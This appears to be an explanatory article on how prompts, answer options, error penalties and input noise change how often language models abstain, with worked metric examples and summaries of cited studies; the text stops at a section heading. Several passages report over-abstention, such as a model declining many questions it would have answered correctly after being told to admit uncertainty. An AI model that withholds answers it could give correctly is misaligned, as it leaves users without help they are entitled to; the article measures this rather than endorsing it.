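# How prompting and input perturbation change abstention rates in large language models

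## What it means for a language model to abstain

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People mostly use one by typing a question and reading the continuation as a reply. Researchers say a model abstains when its reply withholds an answer, as in "I don't know" or "the passage doesn't give enough information". Abstaining is often the right outcome, since a model that lacks a fact otherwise tends to produce a fluent but false answer. But how often a model abstains depends on the wording, layout and examples in the text it receives, as well as on what it could answer correctly.

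*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives this multiple-choice question as an example from its experiments: "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010?" The options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and Sugeno is correct. Suppose a model gives Sugeno a 60% chance of being right (the number is invented).

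- If the prompt simply asks for one of the four options, the model picks Sugeno.
- If the prompt adds a fifth option for declining, along with the advice Kumaran and colleagues used, "It's better to be safe than sorry", then 60% may not be enough, and the model may choose the fifth option.
- If the prompt instead announces one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and minus 100 for a wrong answer (a scheme from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025)), then answering is worth 0.6 − 40 = −39.4 points on average, and a model that maximises its score declines. With a penalty of one point, answering would be worth +0.2, and the same model would answer.

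The model's estimate for Sugeno stays at 60% throughout.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a privately hosted copy of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, a logic puzzle built from nonsense facts and asked whether "Kendra is presidential" follows. When the allowed replies were "True" and "False", the model chained five facts and correctly replied "True". When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, it wrote that a needed fact was missing and replied "Unknown". When they removed that option, the model found a different proof and replied "True" again.

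Every prompt contained all the facts needed to work out the missing answer. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the three-option prompt also asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined", and the final prompt urged the model to pay more attention. It's also hard to tell from one item why the model replied as it did. The model may have become less sure, it may have been equally sure but applied a stricter rule for answering, or the extra option may have prompted the reply regardless of how sure the model was.

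### What counts as an abstention

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree. It counts a bare "I don't know" as full abstention and a reply that declines but then guesses as partial abstention. It lists five kinds of wording: a statement that the model cannot help, a challenge to the question, a range of views with no choice among them, a cautious answer with a warning about risk, and a refusal citing a lack of knowledge or certainty.

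They also sort the reasons for abstaining under three perspectives, with examples:

| Perspective | Reason to abstain | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The query | The accompanying passage is irrelevant | "Who moved to Hollywood in 2004?", with a text about a move to Holyrood |
| The query | The question is incomplete | "What causes the symptoms?" |
| The query | Nobody could know | "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" |
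| The model's knowledge | Confidence is low | The occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, about whom the model has little information |
| The model's knowledge | An error is likely | A hard calculation about a planet and a spotted star |
| Human values | The question treats the model as a person | "Can you promise to keep my secrets?" |
| Human values | An answer could do harm | A request for help in exploiting someone |

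In the formal version, each perspective contributes a score between 0 and 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For any other combination, the designer decides how to combine the scores. This is a proposed design for a system, so it doesn't explain how existing models come to abstain.

The human-values rows mostly describe safety refusal, where a model declines a request because the request or the answer looks harmful. A model may refuse to explain a crime that it could explain, so a safety refusal reveals little about what the model can answer. Experiments on uncertainty therefore tend to exclude these refusals. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, leaves out refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic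 abstention" for withholding an answer that has too little support to be presented as fact.

Hedged replies are harder to classify because a reply such as "Probably Sugeno, but I'm not certain" expresses doubt but still gives the user an answer to check. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) counts a reply as an abstention only if the model doesn't guess, so this hedge would be an answer. But Kirichenko and colleagues count replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats as abstentions.

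Requests for clarification are also hard to classify. In one example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner gives the prescribed dose of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight. Kirichenko and colleagues count that as abstaining, as does *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) in its grading prompt. *Abstain-R1* (2026) treats the two separately in training, rewarding the model for abstaining and also for giving a correct clarification afterwards. That separation seems right, because a model can withhold an answer without asking for anything, and can ask a useful question after answering. Abstention rates from different studies are therefore comparable only when the studies define abstention the same way.

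### Questions the model can't answer and questions nobody can

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It should have abstained because it didn't know the date, though another model, or the same one with a search engine, might find it. The prednisone question is different because it leaves out the dog's weight, without which no model could answer.

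Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions that call for abstention into six scenarios: the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, the facts may have changed since training, the answer depends on personal views, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intent is unclear. The user can supply a missing detail, but adding detail doesn't help when the answer is unknown. Questions about recent events don't fit well in this list because someone with a newspaper could answer many of them. They are more like the question about Kalai's birthday than the one with the missing weight.

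Whether a model is right to abstain depends partly on whether the question has an answer. If a question has no answer as posed, any direct answer is a mistake, and the model should abstain however confident it is. If the question does have an answer, abstaining helps the user when the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, but counts as over-abstention when it would have answered correctly. To tell these two cases apart, Zong and colleagues follow each abstention by requiring the model to give its best guess, known as a forced answer. When researchers say that a model "knows" something, they often mean little more than that it answers correctly when it has to answer.

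### Prompts, sampling and confidence

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it replies, including instructions, the question, and any passages or answer options. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the sampling temperature controls the selection. At zero the model always selects the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes it select less probable ones more often. Above zero, the same prompt can produce an answer on one run and an abstention on the next, so tests of a wording change have to allow for random variation. In the models whose temperature Ling and colleagues could adjust, raising it from 0 to 2.0 changed the abstention rate by at most 7.4 percentage points.

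Training also affects whether a model abstains. A base model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good replies, and developers often follow this with training on human preferences or on problems with checkable answers. Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention during the initial, text-prediction stage, but they report that tuning on examples of abstention makes models better at abstaining, though it sometimes makes them abstain too often. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage abstention because they reward a lucky guess over an admission of ignorance.

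A user can guide a model's replies without retraining it by putting few-shot examples, which are sample questions with replies, before the real question in the prompt. The examples show the model what a reply should look like, and one that ends in "I don't know" also shows that declining is allowed. The multiple-choice format restricts replies to a few labels. Abstentions are easy to count when one label stands for declining, but without such a label the model has no permitted way to abstain.

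Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities of the option numbers immediately after the word "Answer:". Verbal confidence is the rating the model gives when asked how confident it is. In the same experiments, they gave each model the question again with its own answer and had it choose one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither method measures uncertainty directly. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that token probabilities in tuned models may not match how often the answers are right, and that verbal confidence tends to be too high.

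### From confidence to a decision

Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a two-stage process. The model first forms an answer and a level of confidence in it. It then applies a rule, answering if its confidence is above a threshold and abstaining if not. The comparison can be noisy, so a model whose confidence is near the threshold may either answer or abstain. They took the idea from research on humans and animals, including experiments in which an animal can choose whether to take a test. They intend it to describe what the system does and make no claim about how the network carries it out. Zong and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that "confidence is not itself an abstention policy".

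OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show why it helps to keep the stages separate. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Since the two models answered almost the same share correctly, a difference in knowledge probably explains little of the 51-point gap in abstention. A difference in the rule for when to abstain is the more natural explanation, although the models were trained separately and their confidence may well differ too.

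A model can also succeed at one stage of abstention and fail at another. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but still fail to abstain when it isn't.

A change of prompt can therefore alter abstention by several routes. It can change the confidence. Deleting a premise ought to do this, but so can something as trivial as the order of the options: Kumaran and colleagues found that reordering them shifted GPT-4o's accuracy and confidence. It can also change the rule, which is what a stated penalty for errors should do. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, set up their experiments on this basis, with confidence and the decision to answer as separate quantities. A higher penalty should raise the threshold and leave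 confidence alone. (In their tests confidence did hold steady, but so did the decisions.)

A prompt may also trigger an abstention that has little to do with confidence. When Ling and colleagues replaced the "Unknown" option with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it nearly as often. They seem to have been responding to the mere presence of an extra option, but the result isn't conclusive because one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

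The abstention rate alone can't distinguish these routes. Suppose it rises from 10% to 30% after a change in the prompt. If a separate measurement shows that the model's confidence fell, the first stage is at least partly responsible. If confidence held steady and the new abstentions are mostly on the questions where confidence was lowest, the threshold has probably moved. If the new abstentions are about equally common on questions where the model was sure and unsure, confidence probably isn't causing them.

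### Which changes ought to matter

Wen and colleagues describe abstention as "highly sensitive to prompt wording". Whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on how the new wording affects the question.

Some edits to a prompt leave the question and its correct answer the same. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) used typing errors, extra spaces, shuffled answer options and a single simple worked example. They argue that none of these should affect which questions a model lacks the knowledge to answer. They were testing knowledge probes, which are methods for judging from a model's outputs or internal activity whether it knows an answer, but one of those probes simply adds a "none of the above" option and checks whether the model selects it. The same standard applies to abstention in general, so an edit that preserves meaning should not change which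 questions a model abstains on, apart from ordinary variation between runs. If it does, the edit may have changed the model's confidence, since a typing error can make a model less sure. But that confidence is then responding to something irrelevant to the question, which makes the abstention a poor guide to what the model knows.

Other edits make a correct answer impossible, so they should raise abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, including the facts needed to solve them. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) deletes the correct option from a multiple-choice question. One of its measures covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in every run of the original version. Without that restriction, a model that abstained because it never knew the answer could appear to have noticed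 the missing option.

Instructions and payoffs belong to neither group. They don't change the facts of the question, but they do change what the user wants the model to do when it is unsure, so a model that abstains more after a request for caution may just be following instructions. Adding an "Unknown" option is a borderline case, because it leaves the puzzle about Kendra as solvable as before but also suggests that some puzzles may have no solution. Even a legitimate increase in abstention can include questions the model would have answered correctly. When Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, on a set of questions about obscure subjects, the share it answered fell from 97% to 29%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 22%. But when they demanded a best guess after each abstention, more than half of all the model's correct answers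 came from questions it had first declined to answer.

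## How abstention is scored

GPT-5 mini's results are based on whether the model answered each question and whether its answer was right. If the model declined a question, the answer it gave when forced to respond is scored instead. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these outcomes into a table with four cells, and most measures of abstention are ratios of the four counts.

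A hypothetical model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. Under a certain prompt, it declines 20 questions, 10 of which it would have got wrong.

| | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model answers | A = 60 | C = 20 |
| Model declines (forced answer) | B = 10 | D = 10 |

The next table lists the usual measures, where N is the number of questions. The last two columns show what the same model would score if it never declined and if it always declined.

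| Measure | Formula | This model | Never declines | Always declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstention rate | (B + D) / N | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | (A + C) / N | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Selective risk | C / (A + C) | 0.25 | 0.30 | undefined |
| Abstain accuracy | (A + D) / N | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Abstain precision | D / (B + D) | 0.50 | undefined | 0.30 |
| Error capture rate (abstain recall) | D / (C + D) | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
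| Abstain F1 | 2D / (2D + B + C) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Correct-answer retention | A / (A + B) | 0.86 | 1 | 0 |
| J | capture + retention − 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage and selective risk need to be read together. If this model declined questions at random, about 30% of its remaining answers would still be wrong. But if a model is even slightly more likely to decline questions it would get wrong, declining more will usually lower its selective risk, even when it withholds many right answers, as GPT-5 mini did when Zong and colleagues told it to admit uncertainty.

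Abstain accuracy seems to depend on how well the model answers the questions, although Feng and colleagues describe it as independent of this. A model that never abstains has an abstain accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy, here 0.70, and abstaining 20 times doesn't raise the invented model's score above that.

Abstain F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of declined questions that the model would have answered wrongly) and recall (the share of potential errors that the model declined). It does not count A, the correct answers the model gave. As a result, a model that declines every question scores 0.46 in the table, higher than the 0.40 of a model that declines selectively.

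J avoids this. Zong and colleagues treat each abstention as a prediction that the answer would be wrong, and calculate J as the abstention rate among would-be errors minus the abstention rate among would-be right answers, which here is 10/30 − 10/70 = 0.19. J is 1 when the model abstains on every would-be error and no would-be right answer. It is 0 when abstention is unrelated to correctness, so always abstaining and never abstaining both score 0.

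J still implicitly weights errors against withheld right answers. In the example, catching one more error raises J by 1/30, and withholding one more right answer lowers it by 1/70. To maximise J, a model should therefore decline whenever its chance of being right is below 70%, its overall accuracy. For a model with 40% accuracy, the cut-off would be 40%. A user for whom errors are very harmful may reasonably prefer the model with the lower J.

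### One name for several quantities

The names in the table aren't standard. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "abstention rate" to mean recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, rather than the overall frequency of abstention. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) tests methods for making a model avoid a chosen concept and uses the same term for the share of questions about that concept on which the model abstains.

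F1 varies too, because studies disagree about when a model should abstain. Feng and colleagues say it should abstain when its answer would be wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues label each question by whether abstention is appropriate, and compute precision, recall and F1 against those labels. For example, DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday were all wrong, so declining to answer would improve its score under Feng and colleagues' standard. Under an answerability label, declining would lower its precision, because the question has an answer. The over-abstention rate in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* also counts every abstention on an answerable question, even if the model would have answered wrongly.

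Wen and colleagues use five outcomes to score both questions that call for an answer and questions that call for abstention. A reply to the first kind can be right, wrong or an abstention, and a reply to the second can be an abstention or an error. This works for a mixed set of questions, but the researcher must still decide which ones call for abstention.

### Forcing an answer after each abstention

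B and D depend on answers that the model declined to give. Zong and colleagues get these answers in two stages. The model first answers or declines each question, then has to give a best guess for each one it declined. They grade the answers from both stages together, so every question has one answer and one verdict.

Some forced answers are right by luck. On questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would still guess about a quarter correctly, and those abstentions would count as withheld right answers. The model also makes its second-stage guess just after declining to answer, which could affect the guess. The protocol doesn't work for questions with no answer, because any forced answer is wrong.

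An alternative is to collect all the forced answers separately. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, runs every question under a prompt that forbids abstaining, then uses the grades of those answers to judge the model's decisions to answer or abstain under other prompts. Each question keeps the same reference answer throughout, but the model may answer differently under the other prompts.

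Moon's measure of selection regret depends heavily on which answer counts as the one the model "would have given". The measure compares the questions the model declined with the same number of questions ranked lowest by a confidence signal. Keeping the number of abstentions equal makes the comparison fairer. The regret is the number of extra right answers the model lost by declining its own selection, as a share of its abstentions. Averaged over 12 versions of small open models, it was 0.068. It fell to 0.013 when Moon used only questions whose answers hadn't changed between prompts, and rose to 0.148 when he graded each reply on its own answer.

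### When answering pays

None of the measures so far says how much an error costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs λ points and an abstention earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive when p(1 + λ) > λ, so the model should answer when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

and decline when p is lower. At exactly that value the two choices are worth the same. To set a threshold t, a researcher can run the formula backwards and choose the penalty λ = t / (1 − t). That gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (Moon notes that the preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, where the formula gives 3.)

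The rule is much older than language models. Moon credits C. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) with showing that such a threshold is optimal for a system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper for the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

The average score, or utility, is U = (A − λC) / N. The invented model scores (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40 at t = 0.5 and (60 − 3 × 20) / 100 = 0 at t = 0.75. If it had never declined, it would have got half of the declined questions right and scored 0.40 and −0.20. Abstaining therefore adds nothing to its score at the lower threshold and 0.20 at the higher one, because declining such questions raises the score only if the threshold is above one half. Feng and colleagues' "effective reliability", (A − C)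 / N, is this utility with the penalty λ fixed at 1.

Terven and colleagues use a different scale on which a right answer earns 1 − t and an error costs t. The average score then equals

coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

The example scores zero at t = 0.75 because exactly 75% of the answers given are right. Kalai and colleagues have since proposed awarding 1 for a right answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention. The best decision is the same on all three scales, but the size of the difference between models depends on the scale. For example, one difference that Moon measured at t = 0.9 was 0.063 on the penalty scale and 0.006 on the scale that rewards abstention.

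A utility below zero means the model would have done better to decline every question. We can't tell from the utility alone whether the model misestimated its chance of being correct or failed to act on its estimate. Wang and colleagues try to isolate the second failure by comparing each decision to answer or abstain with the model's stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the optimal rule at that confidence. Normalised regret is the distance between the confidence and the threshold, counted only when the decision breaks the rule.

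In the question about the Rosenblatt Award, confidence is 60% and the penalty λ is 100. The threshold for answering is 100/101, or about 0.99, so answering incurs a normalised regret of 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39. Multiplying this by 1 + λ gives the expected loss of 39.4 points.

These two measures assume the stated confidence is accurate, so an overconfident model can score well on them. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on very hard exam questions with high penalties. Qwen3-Next-Think had the lowest normalised regret, 0.025, even though it stated 93.5% confidence on average and lost points overall.

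Moon describes a check that needs no confidence estimate. If the announced threshold doesn't affect what the model believes, the model shouldn't decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and answer the same question at 0.9. Counting such reversals can show that a model isn't following the threshold. But a model that declines every question also has no reversals, so passing the check is only weak evidence that a model follows the threshold.

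### Whether the model declines the same questions

A second prompt, perhaps the first with a typing error, could give the invented model the same four counts (60, 20, 10 and 10), and therefore the same coverage, selective risk, F1, J and utility. The model could still decline different questions under the two prompts. For example, it might decline 8 questions under both prompts, 12 others under only the first, and a different 12 under only the second.

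Zhao and colleagues devised measures for this kind of comparison. They applied these measures to knowledge probes, but the measures work equally well for a model's own abstentions. R₁ and R₂ are the sets of questions the model declines under the two prompts, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets it answers.

- Intersection over union (IoU) for declined questions is |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|, the number declined under both prompts divided by the number declined under at least one. Here it is 8/32 = 0.25.
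- IoU for answered questions is |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|. The model answers 68 questions under both prompts and 92 under at least one, which gives 0.74.
- The harmonic mean of the two IoUs is 0.37. Zhao and colleagues use this as their main measure when they compare two versions of a prompt.
- Decision consistency is the share of all questions that get the same decision both times, (68 + 8) / 100 = 0.76.

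If the 20 questions declined under each prompt had been chosen at random, the two sets would share about 4, and the IoU for declined questions would be about 4/36 = 0.11. The observed IoU of 0.25 is better than chance, but not by much. Decision consistency makes the same result look better because random sets of this size would give 68% agreement.

The gap between decision consistency and the IoU for declined questions widens when abstentions are rare. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, adding extra spaces to the prompt gave a decision consistency of 0.93 but an IoU of 0.25. They attribute this gap to extreme rejection rates.

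IoU has a different weakness because it falls whenever the abstention rates differ. If one prompt leads the model to decline 10 questions and another leads it to decline those 10 plus 30 more, the IoU is only 0.25, even though a stricter threshold applied to unchanged confidence could produce the same result. It therefore helps to check how much of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. In this example all 10 questions do, compared with only 8 of 20 in the example with equal rates.

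Zhao and colleagues also measure answer agreement, which is how often the model gives the same answer to questions accepted both times. They do this because the model's answers can change even when the decisions about whether to abstain are stable. For example, one probe had a harmonic mean of 0.97 across two prompts, but the model repeated its answer on only 68% of the questions the probe accepted both times.

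Some disagreement between prompts is random variation between runs. Moon sampled five replies per question from OLMo 3 7B, an open model, at temperature 1.0. The abstention rate was 66%, close to the 69% at temperature 0, but the model made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions. A study that samples replies should therefore compare repeated runs of each prompt before attributing a low IoU to the wording.

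### Recognising an abstention in a reply

The counts above depend on sorting replies into answers and abstentions. This is easiest when the model has a fixed way to decline, such as the "none of the above" option that Feng and colleagues add to each question, or the exact reply "IDK" that Terven and colleagues require. But offering a fixed reply can change how often the model abstains. When Moon added a line telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", two ways of coding the replies disagreed on 0.4% of them, but the abstention rate at a stated threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%.

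When models answer in free text, researchers can detect abstentions by searching for certain phrases. Under Moon's rule, a reply is an abstention if its first sentence contains one of ten expressions, including "I don't know", "not sure", "cannot answer" and "abstain". *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* adds a rule about length to phrase matching, to catch replies that begin by declining but then comply. It reports 93.8% accuracy.

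Rules that detect abstention by matching set phrases miss abstentions worded differently, which is especially a problem when comparing prompts. If a new prompt makes a model say "I don't know" where it previously evaded the question, the measured abstention rate will rise even though the model withholds the same answers as before.

A second language model can judge whether a reply is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the question and the reply and had it answer "yes" or "no". They report 88% accuracy against human labels. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain that uses the same judge, gives the accuracy in that validation as 82.3%. The two figures may come from different versions of the check. At either accuracy, the judge's mistakes could account for a difference of a few percentage points in abstention rate between prompts.

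Moon's audit compares two judges with the phrase rule. Moon labelled 300 replies as right, wrong or abstaining, without seeing which model wrote them or how the graders had scored them. A separate instance of Claude labelled the same replies and agreed with Moon on 97.3% of them, and Moon then settled the eight disagreements. The table gives each grader's percentage agreement with the final labels. The number in brackets is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

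| Replies | Qwen3-30B as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge | Phrase rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 240 chosen at random | 97.1 (0.95) | 95.4 (0.93) | 83.8 (0.74) |
| 60 on which Qwen3-30B and the rule disagreed | 86.7 (0.79) | 83.3 (0.75) | 10.0 (−0.23) |

The bottom row covers only hard cases, so 10% isn't the rule's general accuracy. Some of the rule's errors are also in marking answers right or wrong, which it does by searching the text for a listed answer. Still, the judges are clearly more accurate than the rule.

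Much of the disagreement comes from abstentions that the models never declare. Across Moon's 12 model versions at a stated threshold of 0.75, the Qwen3-30B judge and the phrase rule both found an abstention in 12.7% of replies. The judge alone found one in another 7.7%, and the rule alone in 1.6%. In three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions were undeclared, so their abstention rate under the rule was close to zero. The gap was widest for RL-Zero General, a reasoning model from the OLMo 3 family. The judge counted 20% of its replies as abstentions, and the rule counted 1%. Moon couldn't resolve that difference.

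For OLMo 3 7B, similar abstention totals hide disagreement about individual replies. Of the same 1,000 replies, the judge counted 702 as abstentions and the rule counted 623, a gap of about 8 percentage points. But they disagreed on 207 replies, and the IoU of their two sets of declined questions was 0.73. The choice of coding alone changed the model's score by 0.273, in a comparison where the two final scores were −0.234 and −0.543. The main cause of the change was 143 replies that the judge counted as abstentions and the rule counted as answers. When forced to answer those questions, the model was right only 18% of the time, so counting the replies as answers adds mostly errors, each with a 3-point penalty.

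The choice of scoring method can affect conclusions as well as scores. With the judge, Moon found that models tended weakly to answer more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold, a difference of 0.062 in the answer rate. With the phrase rule, the direction reversed, and the average difference was −0.032. The rule also graded correctness differently, so how abstentions were coded may not explain the whole change.

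Scorers must also decide how to count replies that stop before reaching an answer. Terven and colleagues count an empty or cut-off reply as an error. Moon counts a reasoning model's reply as an abstention if it reaches the length limit before the reasoning ends. Under this rule, OLMo 3 Think scored −0.43 at a threshold of 0.75; it would have scored −0.94 if the unfinished replies had counted as wrong. One early version of SmolLM3 had a positive score because 99% of its replies hit the length limit and the judge counted many of them as abstentions.

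Selective risk also depends on whether the grader recognises a right answer. Terven and colleagues marked answers by exact matching against a list, and one person then reviewed 150 replies using labels proposed by ChatGPT. The reviewer accepted all 24 abstentions and all 64 answers marked right, but judged that 40 of the answers marked wrong were right. Terven and colleagues chose the sample to cover different kinds of reply, so these 40 errors don't give an error rate for the whole test. Correcting them barely changed the main comparison on one of the two question sets, where the advantage of a trained answer filter over a simpler one fell from 0.01830 to 0.01797.

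## Typing errors, reordered options and worked examples

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether typing errors and similar noise change which questions get declined, but they tested knowledge probes rather than abstentions that models made on their own. A question counts as declined when a probe indicates that the model doesn't know the answer. They attribute any inconsistency to the probes rather than the models, but the two are hard to separate because three of the six probes do little more than ask the model something and read its reply.

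### Six probes and four changes to the prompt

Every probe starts with the model choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question.

| Probe | What happens next | When the question counts as declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | The researchers read the probability the model gave its answer | The probability is below a threshold |
| Stated probability | The model states the probability that its answer is right | The stated figure is below a threshold |
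| Hidden states | A separate classifier reads the model's internal activity | The classifier predicts that the model doesn't know |
| Self-check | The model sees its answer again and labels it true or false | The label is "False" |
| More information | The model says whether it needs more information | The reply is "Yes" |
| None of the above | Nothing, because the question already includes this extra option | The model chose the extra option |

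Zhao and colleagues set the two thresholds and trained the classifier on a separate set of 1,000 questions. They then changed the test prompts in four ways:

- They inserted extra spaces, leaving numbers intact.
- They added, deleted or swapped a letter in one randomly chosen word of the question.
- They shuffled the answer options, always moving the right answer.
- They put one very easy worked example before the question, such as "What is 2+2?", to show the layout without teaching the model anything new.

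They made each of the first three changes three times with different random seeds, and they tried four different worked examples. They tested Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and four Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a set of academic exam questions, and 1,000 from HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible ending to an everyday scene.

### Similar scores from different questions

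These results are for Mistral-7B on MMLU. Abstain F1 "with noise" is the average over spaces, typing errors and shuffled options. Consistency is the harmonic mean of the two IoUs, which compare each changed prompt with the original.

| Probe | F1, original | F1, with noise | F1, one example | Consistency, spaces | Consistency, typing errors | Consistency, shuffled | Consistency, one example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
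| Token probability | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Stated probability | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Hidden states | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Self-check | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| More information | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| None of the above | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

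Noise changed the probes' F1 by at most 0.04, but it also changed which questions they declined, with consistency between 0.39 and 0.76. F1 alone therefore makes the probes look more robust than they are.

The self-check is the clearest case. Mistral labelled its own answer "False" on 49% of questions in their original order and on about 50% after shuffling. The IoU for declined questions implies that only about 63% of those declined in the original order were declined again after shuffling, when chance alone would give 50%. This is partly because the self-check judges a particular answer and shuffling often changed the answer, in which case a different verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Of the questions that passed the check both times, Mistral gave the same answer to only 53%.

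Shuffling the options disturbed most of the probes more than spaces or typing errors did, which fits Kumaran and colleagues' result for GPT-4o. Shuffling probably changes the model's confidence, so the model would decline different questions at the same cut-off.

Some of the figures on shuffling look unreliable. Under the token-probability probe on MMLU, the largest Llama model repeated its answer on 91% of accepted questions after extra spaces were added, but on 19% after the options were shuffled. Shuffling always moved the right answer to a new letter, so a model that was right both times had to change its letter. The 19% may therefore be low because letters were compared instead of the answers they stood for.

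Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. With extra spaces in the MMLU prompts, the consistency of the token-probability probe rose from 0.52 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.78 for the 70-billion one, but the consistency of the none-of-the-above probe fell from 0.47 to 0.23 between the same two models.

### How much of the disagreement is real

The consistency scores are hard to compare across probes because the probes decline very different numbers of questions. The none-of-the-above probe on Mistral declined 6.2% of MMLU questions originally and 5% to 7% with noise. An IoU of 0.25 for declined questions means it declined roughly 40% of the same questions again, compared with about 6% by chance. The self-check scores higher on consistency after shuffling (0.46 against 0.39), but it repeats its decisions at a rate only a little above chance. On this evidence, the none-of-the-above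 probe seems more stable.

The same problem would affect any comparison between current models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and found abstention rates from 0.0% to 63.0% on questions whose right answer was among the options. Suppose a model is given 100 questions, and typing errors make it answer 2 that it used to decline and decline 2 that it used to answer. The IoU for declined questions is 4/8 = 0.50 if the model originally declined 6 questions, and 61/65 = 0.94 if it declined 63.

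Fitting the thresholds adds further instability. On HellaSwag, Mistral abstained on 99.4% of questions under the stated-probability probe with the original prompt, and on 81%, 78% and 99% in the three versions with extra spaces. Consistency was 0.24 with spaces, 0.13 with typing errors and 0.05 with shuffled options. Zhao and colleagues traced this to the fitting procedure, which had picked thresholds as high as 0.98 and as low as 0.01. When they replaced such extreme values with 0.5, the three consistencies rose to 0.53, 0.41 and 0.48, so much of the apparent change in what Mistral "knew" came from changes in the threshold.

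Cut-offs also explain the paper's finding that two probes can agree on as few as 7% of questions for the same model and prompt. Mistral's abstention rate on HellaSwag was 6.8% with the none-of-the-above probe and 99.4% with the stated-probability probe. With rates that far apart, the two probes could agree on at most 7.4% of questions, however well each one tracked the model's confidence.

Zhao and colleagues don't report results from running the unchanged prompt twice. They argue that chance didn't cause the inconsistency, because the results varied little between random seeds. But this only shows that each changed prompt disagreed with the original by a similar amount from seed to seed, and a second run of the original might also have disagreed with the first. They ran Llama and Mistral at a temperature of 0.1, so a rerun would probably have agreed with the original much better than the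 changed prompts did, but the size of the difference is unknown without one.

### Irrelevant text and the missing baseline

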